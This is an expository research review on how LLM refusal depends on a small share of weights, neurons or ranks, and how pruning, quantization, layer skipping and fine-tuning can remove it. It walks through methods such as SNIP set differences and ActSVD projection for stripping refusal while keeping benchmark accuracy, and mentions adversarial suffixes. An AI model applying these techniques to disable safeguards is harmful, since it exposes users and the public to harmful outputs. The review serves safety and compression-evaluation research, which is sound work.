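# Sparse safety-critical parameters in language models, and what pruning, quantization and layer skipping do to them

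## Background on refusal, compression and variable depth

Safety-critical parameters are those whose removal weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests much more than its ability at ordinary tasks. Refusal, such as declining to give instructions for committing fraud, is the safety behaviour that nearly all studies of these parameters measure. Several research groups report that it depends on a small share of a model's parameters. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, for example, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to about 3 percent of a chat model's weights.

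Engineers often shrink models before running them by deleting parameters, storing them with fewer bits, or sending each input through only some of the layers. They then check that the model still does well on standard tests. If refusal depends on a small set of parameters, a model could pass those tests even though it no longer refuses harmful requests.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers (its activations) that starts as a fixed code for the token and changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues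 (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each block reads from it and writes its result back by addition. With $x_l$ for the stream at the start of layer $l$, and leaving out some normalization steps:

$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attention}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = \tilde{x}_l + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\tilde{x}_l)$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers added. A model can run with a layer missing because the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape, just without the missing layer's contribution. After the last layer, an output head turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

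Researchers have looked for refusal in units ranging from single weights to whole layers. A weight is one number in the matrices that the model's blocks multiply their inputs by, and an 8-billion-parameter model has roughly 8 billion of them. A neuron is either one hidden unit of a feed-forward block or one row or column of a weight matrix, with all its weights. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) use the hidden-unit sense, in which a large model has over two million neurons. A rank is one of the simple matrices that add up to a full weight matrix. Each responds to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output, and a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is a sum of at most 4,096 of them. A layer is a full pair of attention and feed-forward blocks; Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32. Papers don't all use these terms the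 same way. Wei and colleagues, for example, call single weights "neurons", which can mislead because 3 percent of the weights may be spread across nearly every neuron in the usual sense.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further to make a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, it learns to produce the answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher.

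Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined what this later training changes. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal to continue. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. A base model has evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed by making the opening words likely and changing little else.

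Chat models seem to have learned this shortcut. When Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models along the text of harmful answers, the two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less later. They argue that this happens because people seldom write training examples that begin to help and then refuse, and because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same concentration on early tokens from the mathematics of gradient descent. Other training can affect later tokens more. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. Where refusal does depend on the opening words, though, a small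 disturbance to the first prediction may determine the whole answer.

### The refusal direction

That first prediction comes from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations there over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They called the resulting vector the refusal direction and tested it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the stream's component along this direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, with little effect on other abilities. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

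Later work found that one direction is too few to describe refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals to assist crime and replies to questions that lack necessary information. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. The refusal signal still occupies a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

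None of this establishes how many parameters are involved, because a direction is a property of activations, and many weights across many layers may contribute to it.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Refusing a harmful request takes at least two steps, recognizing the harm and deciding to refuse, and models appear to represent them separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. A few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the start of the assistant's turn, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also appended to harmless requests a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's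 answer from "no" to "yes", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in five model families, the two directions lie close together at mid-depth and are furthest apart in the late layers.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Further training on harmless data, such as general instructions, can weaken refusal. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied the unchanged probes to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked harmful above harmless requests almost without error in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. At the last token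 of the full prompt, however, the 84 versions whose refusals had clearly weakened kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between the two kinds of request, compared with 87 percent in the others.

A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Fine-tuning also adjusts weights without removing any, so the result may not carry over to compression. It does make the central question more precise by separating two possible failures. A model may represent that a request is harmful but answer it anyway because the parameters that turn recognition into refusal are missing or were not run on that input. Compression might instead damage recognition itself. The two failures would need different repairs, but a count of unsafe answers does not distinguish them.

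### Pruning, quantization and partial execution

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole neurons or layers. Engineers usually score each weight using a sample of text, called calibration data, and remove those with the lowest scores. Wanda, a common scoring method, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the inputs that reach it. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 with inputs of size 2 scores 0.2, so the smaller weight stays. If the calibration data contains no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusing them may score low. Coarser methods work on whole layers. For comparison, *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) uses ShortGPT, which deletes layers, and LaCo, which merges them, each reducing a 32-layer model to 24 layers.

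Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less exactly. Models usually come with 16 bits per weight; 4 bits leave only 16 possible values. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes a simple 4-bit format from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Each group of 32 weights shares one scale, every weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, and the restored weight is the scale times that number. Here are four weights from an invented group whose scale is 0.08:

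| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.64 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Divided by the scale | −8.00 | 3.88 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stored number | −8 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Restored weight | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

The largest weight in a group sets the scale, so the small weights in that group can lose precision. The 0.02 rounds to zero, which has the same effect as pruning it. If the largest weight had been −0.16, the scale would be 0.02 and both small weights would survive intact. Some 4-bit formats space their 16 available values evenly and others place them more densely near zero, so two 4-bit builds of one model can round the same weight differently. Formats also differ in group size, and *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) gives 16 to 128 values as the usual range. Kurt found that the smallest 3-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B took up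 77 percent less space than the original, and that its average score fell from 69.5 to 65.5 on five benchmarks, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests.

Early exit and layer skipping save computation without changing the weights. With early exit, the model stops after some layer and passes the residual stream straight to the output head. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that a 32-layer model needed an average of 23.45 layers per token to reach its final prediction on one coding prompt, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved at most 26 percent of the computation. Layer skipping omits chosen layers and continues with later ones. In several recent designs, a small added network called a router makes that choice separately for each token and layer. Its choices can differ between prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and decoding,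 when it generates the answer token by token.

A mixture-of-experts model is designed from the start to run only some of its parameters for each token. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the eight models in the probe study by Cao and colleagues, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for any one token. Designs in which the input determines which parts of the model run, including routed layer skipping, are called conditional computation. In these designs, the safety-critical parameters can all be in memory and still not be used for a given answer.

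### How researchers score safety

The basic measurement is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model carries out. Papers call it the attack success rate, the harmful-response rate or the unsafe-response rate. AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used sets.

Measuring how often a model refuses requires a way to classify its answers. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treat every answer without one as unsafe. Kazemi and colleagues reject this method because a model can apologize and then supply the harmful content, or decline without any stock phrase. Compression adds another source of error, because a badly damaged model may produce gibberish, which the method counts as compliance since it contains no apology. Most recent studies use a second language model as judge. Cao and colleagues used two judge models, which agreed on 98.7 percent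 of answers from the models fine-tuned with a lightweight method. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) has separate labels for repetitive and unclear answers, so its refusal and compliance rates need not add up to 100 percent.

Even with an accurate judge, a low unsafe-response rate can mislead, because a model may also refuse harmless requests or be unable to write a usable answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruned models that declined almost every request involving harmful content, even requests only to identify it. Researchers can detect this with the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. They often measure it on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. To detect models that can no longer write a usable answer, they can measure task ability, meaning performance on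 ordinary benchmarks. If unsafe responses rise while false refusals fall, the model has become more compliant in general. If both rise, it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Either pattern points to a loss specific to safety only if task ability has held up.

### Deliberate removal and side effects

Wei and colleagues searched for weights that mattered to refusal but little to anything else, and removed them. This experiment measures how concentrated refusal is. It gives much weaker evidence about models pruned to save memory, because those pruning methods select weights on other grounds. Pruning half of all weights at random would remove about half of the safety-critical ones, and task ability would probably fail along with refusal. A method that protects task ability well is more worrying, because it could keep the weights that benchmark performance depends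 on and unintentionally remove those that only refusal depends on.

Li and Harris measured a rise in harmful responses from 8.33 to 41.67 percent when a Llama model ran with a layer-skipping scheme designed only to save computation. Whether ordinary pruning and quantization do similar damage depends on which parameters they alter, and that has to be measured for each method.

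## Removing about 3 percent of the weights of Llama 2 chat

A model uses many of the same weights to refuse a request as to answer one. To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, for example, it has to parse the sentence, know what fraud is, and write a grammatical reply. Wei and colleagues at Princeton University therefore scored every weight twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary answers, and selected those that scored high only on refusals. Most later studies of safety-critical parameters use or dispute this comparison.

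### Scoring a single weight

Engineers had already developed scores for deciding which weights a model can do without. SNIP, the score behind the study's main results, estimates how much the model's loss would change if one weight became zero. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability of a known response to a known prompt, so it grows as the model becomes less likely to give that response. For a weight $W_{ij}$ and a set $D$ of example prompts and responses:

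$$I_{\mathrm{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\, W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight gives a straight-line estimate of how setting that weight to zero would change the loss. The formula averages absolute values, so a weight that helps on some examples and hurts on others still scores high. Because the estimate treats each weight alone, it can be far off when millions are removed together, so the team had to remove the weights and test the model to measure the actual effect.

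Wanda, the pruning score that multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its inputs, needs no derivative:

$$I_{\mathrm{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values that arrive from input $j$ over all the tokens of the responses, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda measures a weight's effect on the output of its own matrix, whereas SNIP measures its effect on the model's final prediction. A weight can therefore have a high Wanda score even if later layers don't use its contribution. In early trials the team found SNIP slightly better and used it to compare refusals with ordinary answers.

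### Separating refusal from everything else

Within each row of a weight matrix, let $S^s(q)$ be the top $q$ percent of weights by their score on refusals, and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$ percent by their score on ordinary answers. (The $u$ stands for utility, the paper's word for task ability.) The safety-critical weights are the set difference, meaning everything in the refusal set that is not also in the utility set:

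$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p)$$

Here is an invented row of five weights with SNIP scores. Each score is the size of the weight times the average size of its derivative.

| Weight | Value | Derivative, refusals | Refusal score | Derivative, ordinary answers | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | −0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
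| D | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| E | −0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Suppose we take the top 40 percent of each list, which is two weights. A and B rank highest for refusals, and A and C rank highest for ordinary answers. A is on both lists, so we drop it, which leaves only B from the refusal list. Setting B to zero should change the loss on refusals by about 0.30 and the loss on ordinary answers by only 0.02. B is also the second-smallest weight in the row, so a compression method that deleted the smallest weights first would delete it early.

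With a cut-off of 5 percent on both lists, 2.41 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights were on the refusal list but not the utility list, so about half of the top refusal weights were also top utility weights. The cut-off applies to each row separately, so the refusal list draws evenly on the whole model. This makes the procedure poorly suited to locating refusal within the model, though it can show that removing a small share of weights is enough to break refusal.

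### The same separation for ranks

The team also removed whole ranks, the simple matrices that add up to a weight matrix. They devised a method called ActSVD to find the ranks that matter most on a given set of examples. With $W$ for the matrix and $X$ for all the inputs that reach it while the model writes the responses, ActSVD looks for the matrix of rank at most $r$ whose outputs come closest to the originals:

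$$\widehat{W} = \underset{\mathrm{rank}\,M \le r}{\arg\min}\; \lVert WX - MX \rVert_F^2 = UU^{\top}W$$

The squared norm adds up the squared errors over all outputs. The $r$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the outputs $WX$ as possible. A standard algorithm, the singular value decomposition, finds them. Multiplying by $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ keeps the part of an output that lies along these directions and discards the rest.

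From the refusals the team computed one such projection, $\Pi^s$, and from the ordinary answers another, $\Pi^u$. They then subtracted this component from the weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

$\Pi^s W$ keeps the part of the matrix's output that lies along the main refusal directions, and multiplying by $I - \Pi^u$ then removes whatever part of that lies along the main directions of ordinary answers. This orthogonal projection is the rank-level counterpart of the set difference used for single weights.

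The protection is only partial. In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, refusals lie along (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary answers along (1, 0). The subtraction changes a refusal output of (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0) and an ordinary output of (1, 0) to (1, −0.48). The ordinary output keeps its exact component along the ordinary direction but gains an error in the perpendicular direction, and only a benchmark can show whether that error matters.

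### The trial on Llama 2 chat

All the tests used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat. The team took 420 harmful requests from AdvBench for scoring and collected the 7B model's refusals to them. They set aside another 100 AdvBench requests for testing. The ordinary answers came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of instructions and responses, after the team removed anything related to safety. Each set of scores used 128 examples.

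The researchers tested each altered model on the requests in three ways. Under standard conditions, the model also received its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In the suffix condition, each request ended with text that an optimizer had found to elicit compliance. In the sampling condition, the model answered each request five times with more randomness, and one unsafe answer was enough to count as a safety failure. The researchers measured task ability as average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where the unmodified 7B model scored 0.58.

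| Removed from the 7B model | Unsafe, standard | Unsafe, suffixes | Unsafe, five samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 percent of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 2.10 percent of weights | 70% | 99% | 91% | 0.53 |
| 2.41 percent of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| At most 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | 71% | 97% | 91% | 0.58 |

Under standard conditions, the unmodified model had an unsafe-response rate of zero. Removing less than 3 percent of its weights (roughly 200 million) raised the rate above 90 percent. The rank result is more striking in one respect, because the model's accuracy did not change even though it failed to refuse 71 percent of plain harmful requests. The team tried a wide range of cut-offs and reported the most favourable trade-offs on the same 100 requests, so a fresh set of requests might give somewhat lower rates.

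The model in the first row still refused 94 percent of plain requests but almost none that were followed by a suffix, so a test with only plain requests would have missed most of the damage. Part of this weakness existed before pruning, since the unmodified 7B model did not fully resist the suffixes. The unmodified 13B model did resist them, but after removal of 0.66 percent of its weights it failed on 82 percent.

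Removing 1.72 percent of the larger model's weights also eliminated most of its refusals, with a standard unsafe-response rate of 96 percent and an accuracy of 0.54. Removing ranks was less effective in this model. In the settings that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above, the standard unsafe-response rate reached at most 41 percent, and the one reported setting that reached 91 percent had an accuracy of 0.52. Removing ranks therefore eliminated most refusals with little loss of accuracy only in the smaller model.

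### Removing other parts of the model

Several comparisons show that the separation step matters for preserving accuracy. When the team removed the 7B model's top refusal weights without first setting aside those that ordinary answers also needed, refusals disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the top refusal rank lowered it to 0.38. Guessing on these six benchmarks gives about 0.375, so both models had lost practically all the ability the benchmarks measure. Removing 10 percent of the weights at random was also enough to lower accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weaken refusal.

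Probes were less useful than the set difference for finding the parameters that safety depends on. The researchers trained one probe on each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention blocks. About half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with more than 95 percent accuracy, and the weakest reached 78 percent. The researchers then removed between 10 and 300 of the heads with the most accurate probes. At the same task accuracy, this produced fewer unsafe responses than removing the set difference. Information about harm seems to be available almost everywhere in the attention blocks, so a probe's high accuracy does little to show which heads matter for safety. A head is also a much coarser unit than a weight, which puts the probes at a disadvantage in this comparison.

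Refusal and task ability overlapped less in feed-forward blocks than in attention blocks. For each matrix in the 7B model, the team took the top 5 percent of weights on each list and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on either. A similar measure for ranks gave the same result. Low overlap makes refusal easier to isolate in the feed-forward blocks, but it does not show that refusal depends on them more. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a more direct test of dependence, in which researchers transplanted weights between models from two families. They found that feed-forward weights carried more of the refusal behaviour than attention weights did.

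Wei and colleagues also did the reverse, deleting the weights that scored lowest on refusals. The 7B model's standard unsafe-response rate stayed close to zero with up to 55 percent of its weights removed, and its resistance to repeated sampling improved slightly. In the 13B model, deleting weights by SNIP score also gave a slight improvement, but deleting them by Wanda score made the model less robust. This may be the study's most useful result for ordinary compression, because it suggests that pruning by itself need not harm refusal if the calibration data contains refusals.

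### How much ability the removal cost

The paper describes task ability as largely unaffected, and for this the team required an average accuracy above 0.5. That floor is low. Three of the six benchmarks (BoolQ, RTE and WinoGrande) offer two choices per question, and three (HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and OpenbookQA) offer four. Guessing therefore yields an average of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.50 + 3 \times 0.25}{6} = 0.375$$

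The unmodified 7B model scored 0.58, only 0.205 above that. A model at the floor of 0.50 has lost 0.08 of this margin, or 39 percent of its measurable ability. The model with 92 percent unsafe responses had an accuracy of 0.51, so the removal cost it

$$\frac{0.58 - 0.51}{0.58 - 0.375} \approx 34 \text{ percent}$$

of its above-chance accuracy. At 0.53, where the standard unsafe-response rate was 70 percent, the loss was 24 percent. An engineer who saw a compressed model lose a quarter or a third of its margin over guessing would probably not ship it. An average over six benchmarks can also hide a much larger loss on one of them.

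These calculations weaken the claim about single weights but leave the rank result for the 7B model nearly intact, because accuracy did not fall in that case. They also don't overturn the main finding, since losing a third of measurable ability is far less damage than going from no unsafe responses to 92 percent. But the 3 percent of weights are not exclusively safety weights, because removing them also noticeably reduces the model's ability.

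### What counted as an unsafe answer

Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as unsafe, so some of the answers they counted as unsafe may have been gibberish. The benchmarks don't rule this out, because the usual software for multiple-choice tasks of this kind compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given options and doesn't require it to write anything. A model could in principle score 0.51 and still write incoherent paragraphs.

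This matters more when the damage is severe. The models that lost their top refusal weights, without first separating out those also needed for general ability, scored no better than guessing, so their "complete loss of safety" may largely be a loss of the ability to produce coherent language. *Mask2Shield* (2026), which retrains models so that refusal survives the loss of neurons, used a second model to check whether answers were valid. After 10 percent of feed-forward dimensions were deleted, none of the 313 answers was valid, so the unsafe-response rate could no longer show a selective loss of safety. The rank result on the 7B model is the least exposed to this objection because accuracy was unchanged, though it would be more convincing with a judge that read the answers.

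Llama 2 chat opens nearly all of its refusals with the same few words, so the examples the researchers used to score refusal were much alike. They made two versions of these examples, one with the full refusal and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". Both led to nearly the same trade-off between unsafe responses and accuracy. Many of the weights they found may therefore be the ones that produce the apology. That would fit the evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and it leaves open whether the altered models could still detect a harmful request. The researchers note that models with other safety training might behave differently. In 2024 they had few strongly aligned open models to choose from, and they tested only this family.

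### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If refusal depends on identifiable weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning is an obvious way to protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7B model with harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset, freezing larger and larger shares of the weights in order of their refusal scores. The table gives the standard unsafe-response rate after training.

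| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19 percent | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48 percent | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67 percent | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the safety-critical weights helped when the model was trained on ten examples. With 100 examples, it made almost no difference, even though training could adjust only the third of the weights that ranked lowest for refusal. Keeping the safety-critical weights intact is evidently not enough to preserve refusal. An engineer who exempted them from pruning or rounding would still have to test the compressed model, because changes to other weights can have the same effect as removing the safety-critical ones.

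Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates routes through the model that bypass the original mechanism, but they did not look for these routes inside the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of a newer model after the same kind of training. They first confirmed the effect, using a language model as judge. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the unsafe-response rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, so the training damaged more than refusal. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the same 100 examples led to unsafe-response rates of only 2.4 and 4.5 percent. Harmless data is dangerous in this setting mainly when training changes the weights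 a lot.

To see where refusal failed, Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama with extra refusal training and converted its residual stream into word predictions after every layer. In the fine-tuned copy, words of refusal still gained probability through the middle and late layers, but words of compliance gained earlier and ended up ahead. Starting the answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut this copy's unsafe-response rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any retraining, and ten safety examples were enough to bring it to zero. Replacing the final layer's activations with those from before the fine-tuning restored 96.9 percent of refusal's lead over compliance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so a large recovery was almost guaranteed.

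On this account, changes to the unfrozen weights in the earlier experiment may have left the refusal mechanism working but strengthened compliance until it outweighed refusal, rather than creating a way around the mechanism. Both explanations predict the same unsafe-response rates, and nobody has yet examined the internals of the partly frozen models to tell which is correct.

Other groups have had more success with freezing. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on ten examples meant to shift its identity and measured a jailbreak rate of 99.8 percent. Freezing the bottom three of its 32 layers reduced the rate to 79.6 percent, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.15 percent. Those six layers hold less than a fifth of the model's weights, so the choice of weights mattered more than their number. This result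 conflicts less with Wei and colleagues' findings than it appears to, because they also found that freezing helped against ten examples. Their negative result was for 50 and 100 examples.

There is also a theoretical argument against relying on this kind of protection. Many defences try to keep training updates perpendicular to the directions in weight space that safety depends on. According to a proof in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), even if updates start out perpendicular, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the training path back towards those directions. Frozen weights can't drift in this way, but a safety-critical direction may run through thousands of weights, including many that are not frozen.

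### Repeating the search with other data and models

If the set difference finds a real component of the model, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten collections on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and both Llama 2 chat models. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights in all ten sets by the number in at least one. Before the separation from task ability, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46 for SNIP and 0.55 to 0.72 for Wanda. Afterward, it was only 0.15 to 0.26 for SNIP and 0.25 to 0.37 for Wanda.

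Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten sets. Ten random sets of a few percent each would have essentially no weights in common, so an overlap of 0.15 to 0.37 points to a real shared core, although many other weights vary with the topic. When each collection of requests covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the sets for similar kinds overlapped more, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The group compared the sets without removing the weights, so it remains possible that two rather different sets could each be enough to disable refusal. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to protect a fixed list of weights, because the list will depend on the requests used to make it.

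*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) repeated both the set difference and the low-rank projection, again on Llama 2 7B chat. Hardware faults can corrupt the weights of a model stored on a phone or other local device, and Karamat and Chamon wanted to know how few corrupted weights could matter. Removing 2.95 percent of the model's weights using Wanda scores made 91 percent of responses unsafe, very close to the 2024 result, and lowered accuracy on a small set of benchmarks from 52.2 to 47.1 percent.

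Karamat and Chamon then restricted the removal to particular matrices, which the original study had not done. The matrix through which each feed-forward block writes to the residual stream stood out. Removing weights only there, about 13 million or 0.19 percent of the model, produced 53 percent unsafe responses at an accuracy of 51.6 percent. Removing weights from the corresponding output matrix of the attention blocks produced 20 percent, from which they infer that this matrix matters less. But they removed only about a fifth as many weights there, which may explain part of the difference. They also scored answers by refusal phrases and left a comparison with random removal to future work. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much of the 53 percent is due to the choice of weights and how much to damaging a sensitive matrix.

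Evidence from newer models is less direct. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply small changes to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B alter the probability of a given answer, and in how many independent directions. The strongest direction accounted for 49 percent of the sensitivity captured in the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27 percent for answers to science questions. Sensitivity was therefore more concentrated for refusals, but refusals also resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do, and that similarity alone would concentrate the sensitivity.

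In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a low-rank projection modelled on ActSVD to restore refusal in newer chat models that had lost it through fine-tuning. They took the difference in weights between the original chat model and a copy without refusals, kept only the part in a low-rank refusal subspace, and added that part to the fine-tuned model. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to classify news went from refusing 4 percent of AdvBench requests to refusing all of them, while its classification accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. When they added the whole difference without the projection, the model refused 51 percent and its accuracy fell to 0.69. For Qwen2.5 7B, the projection made little difference, since adding the whole difference restored 99 percent of refusals without reducing accuracy.

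In one of these two newer models, adding a low-rank component restored refusal much more cleanly than adding the full change in weights. Adding a component is a different test from removing it, so we can't tell from the repaired models whether refusal normally depends on that component alone. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that any such subspace is exclusive to safety.

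## How few neurons refusal depends on

Wei and colleagues removed 3 percent of the individual weights in Llama 2. Studies that count whole neurons report figures ranging from a single neuron to about 5 percent of all neurons. Much of this variation arises because some experiments test whether a set of neurons is enough to restore refusal, others whether refusal fails without them, and others whether interfering with them is enough to suppress it.

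The counts can be far apart even for the same model. Suppose, for example, that ten neurons each add 1 to a refusal score on a harmful request, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 6.

| Experiment | Total push | Outcome | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one neuron | 9 | Refuses | That neuron is not necessary |
| Delete five neurons | 5 | Complies | The five are jointly necessary |
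| Supply six neurons' activity to a model in which all ten are silent | 6 | Refuses | Six are sufficient to restore refusal |
| Force one neuron to −5 | 4 | Complies | One is sufficient to suppress refusal |

The number of neurons that refusal "depends on" in this model varies by experiment and can be one, five or six. Pruning deletes neurons, so the tests most relevant to it are those that check whether neurons are necessary for refusal.

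### Restoring refusal with borrowed activations

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training. (The study appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*.) They counted the hidden units of feed-forward blocks, of which Llama 2 7B has 352,256. Starting from the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations and then gave a copy preference training for harmlessness. They ran both copies over the same answers and scored each neuron $i$ by how much its activation $a_i$ differed over all $T$ answer tokens:

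$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\mathrm{before}}(t) - a_i^{\mathrm{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

A high score shows that training changed a neuron's activity, but not that the change makes answers safer. To test this, the team generated answers with the copy that had no safety training, replacing the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with those from the safety-trained copy. For each token, they ran both copies on the text so far, transferred the activations, and used the copy without safety training to generate the next token.

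Patching in the activations of 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained copy recovered over 90 percent of that copy's performance, by the paper's measure. Those neurons make up 5.7 percent of the total in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores. On BeaverTails, the set of harmful questions used for the main test, patching moved Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly past the safety-trained copy's −11.8. Measured as a share of the gap between the two copies, recovery was below 90 percent in most of the other cases. It was 97 percent for Mistral and 81 percent for Gemma on BeaverTails, and between 71 and 82 percent for all three models on HarmBench.

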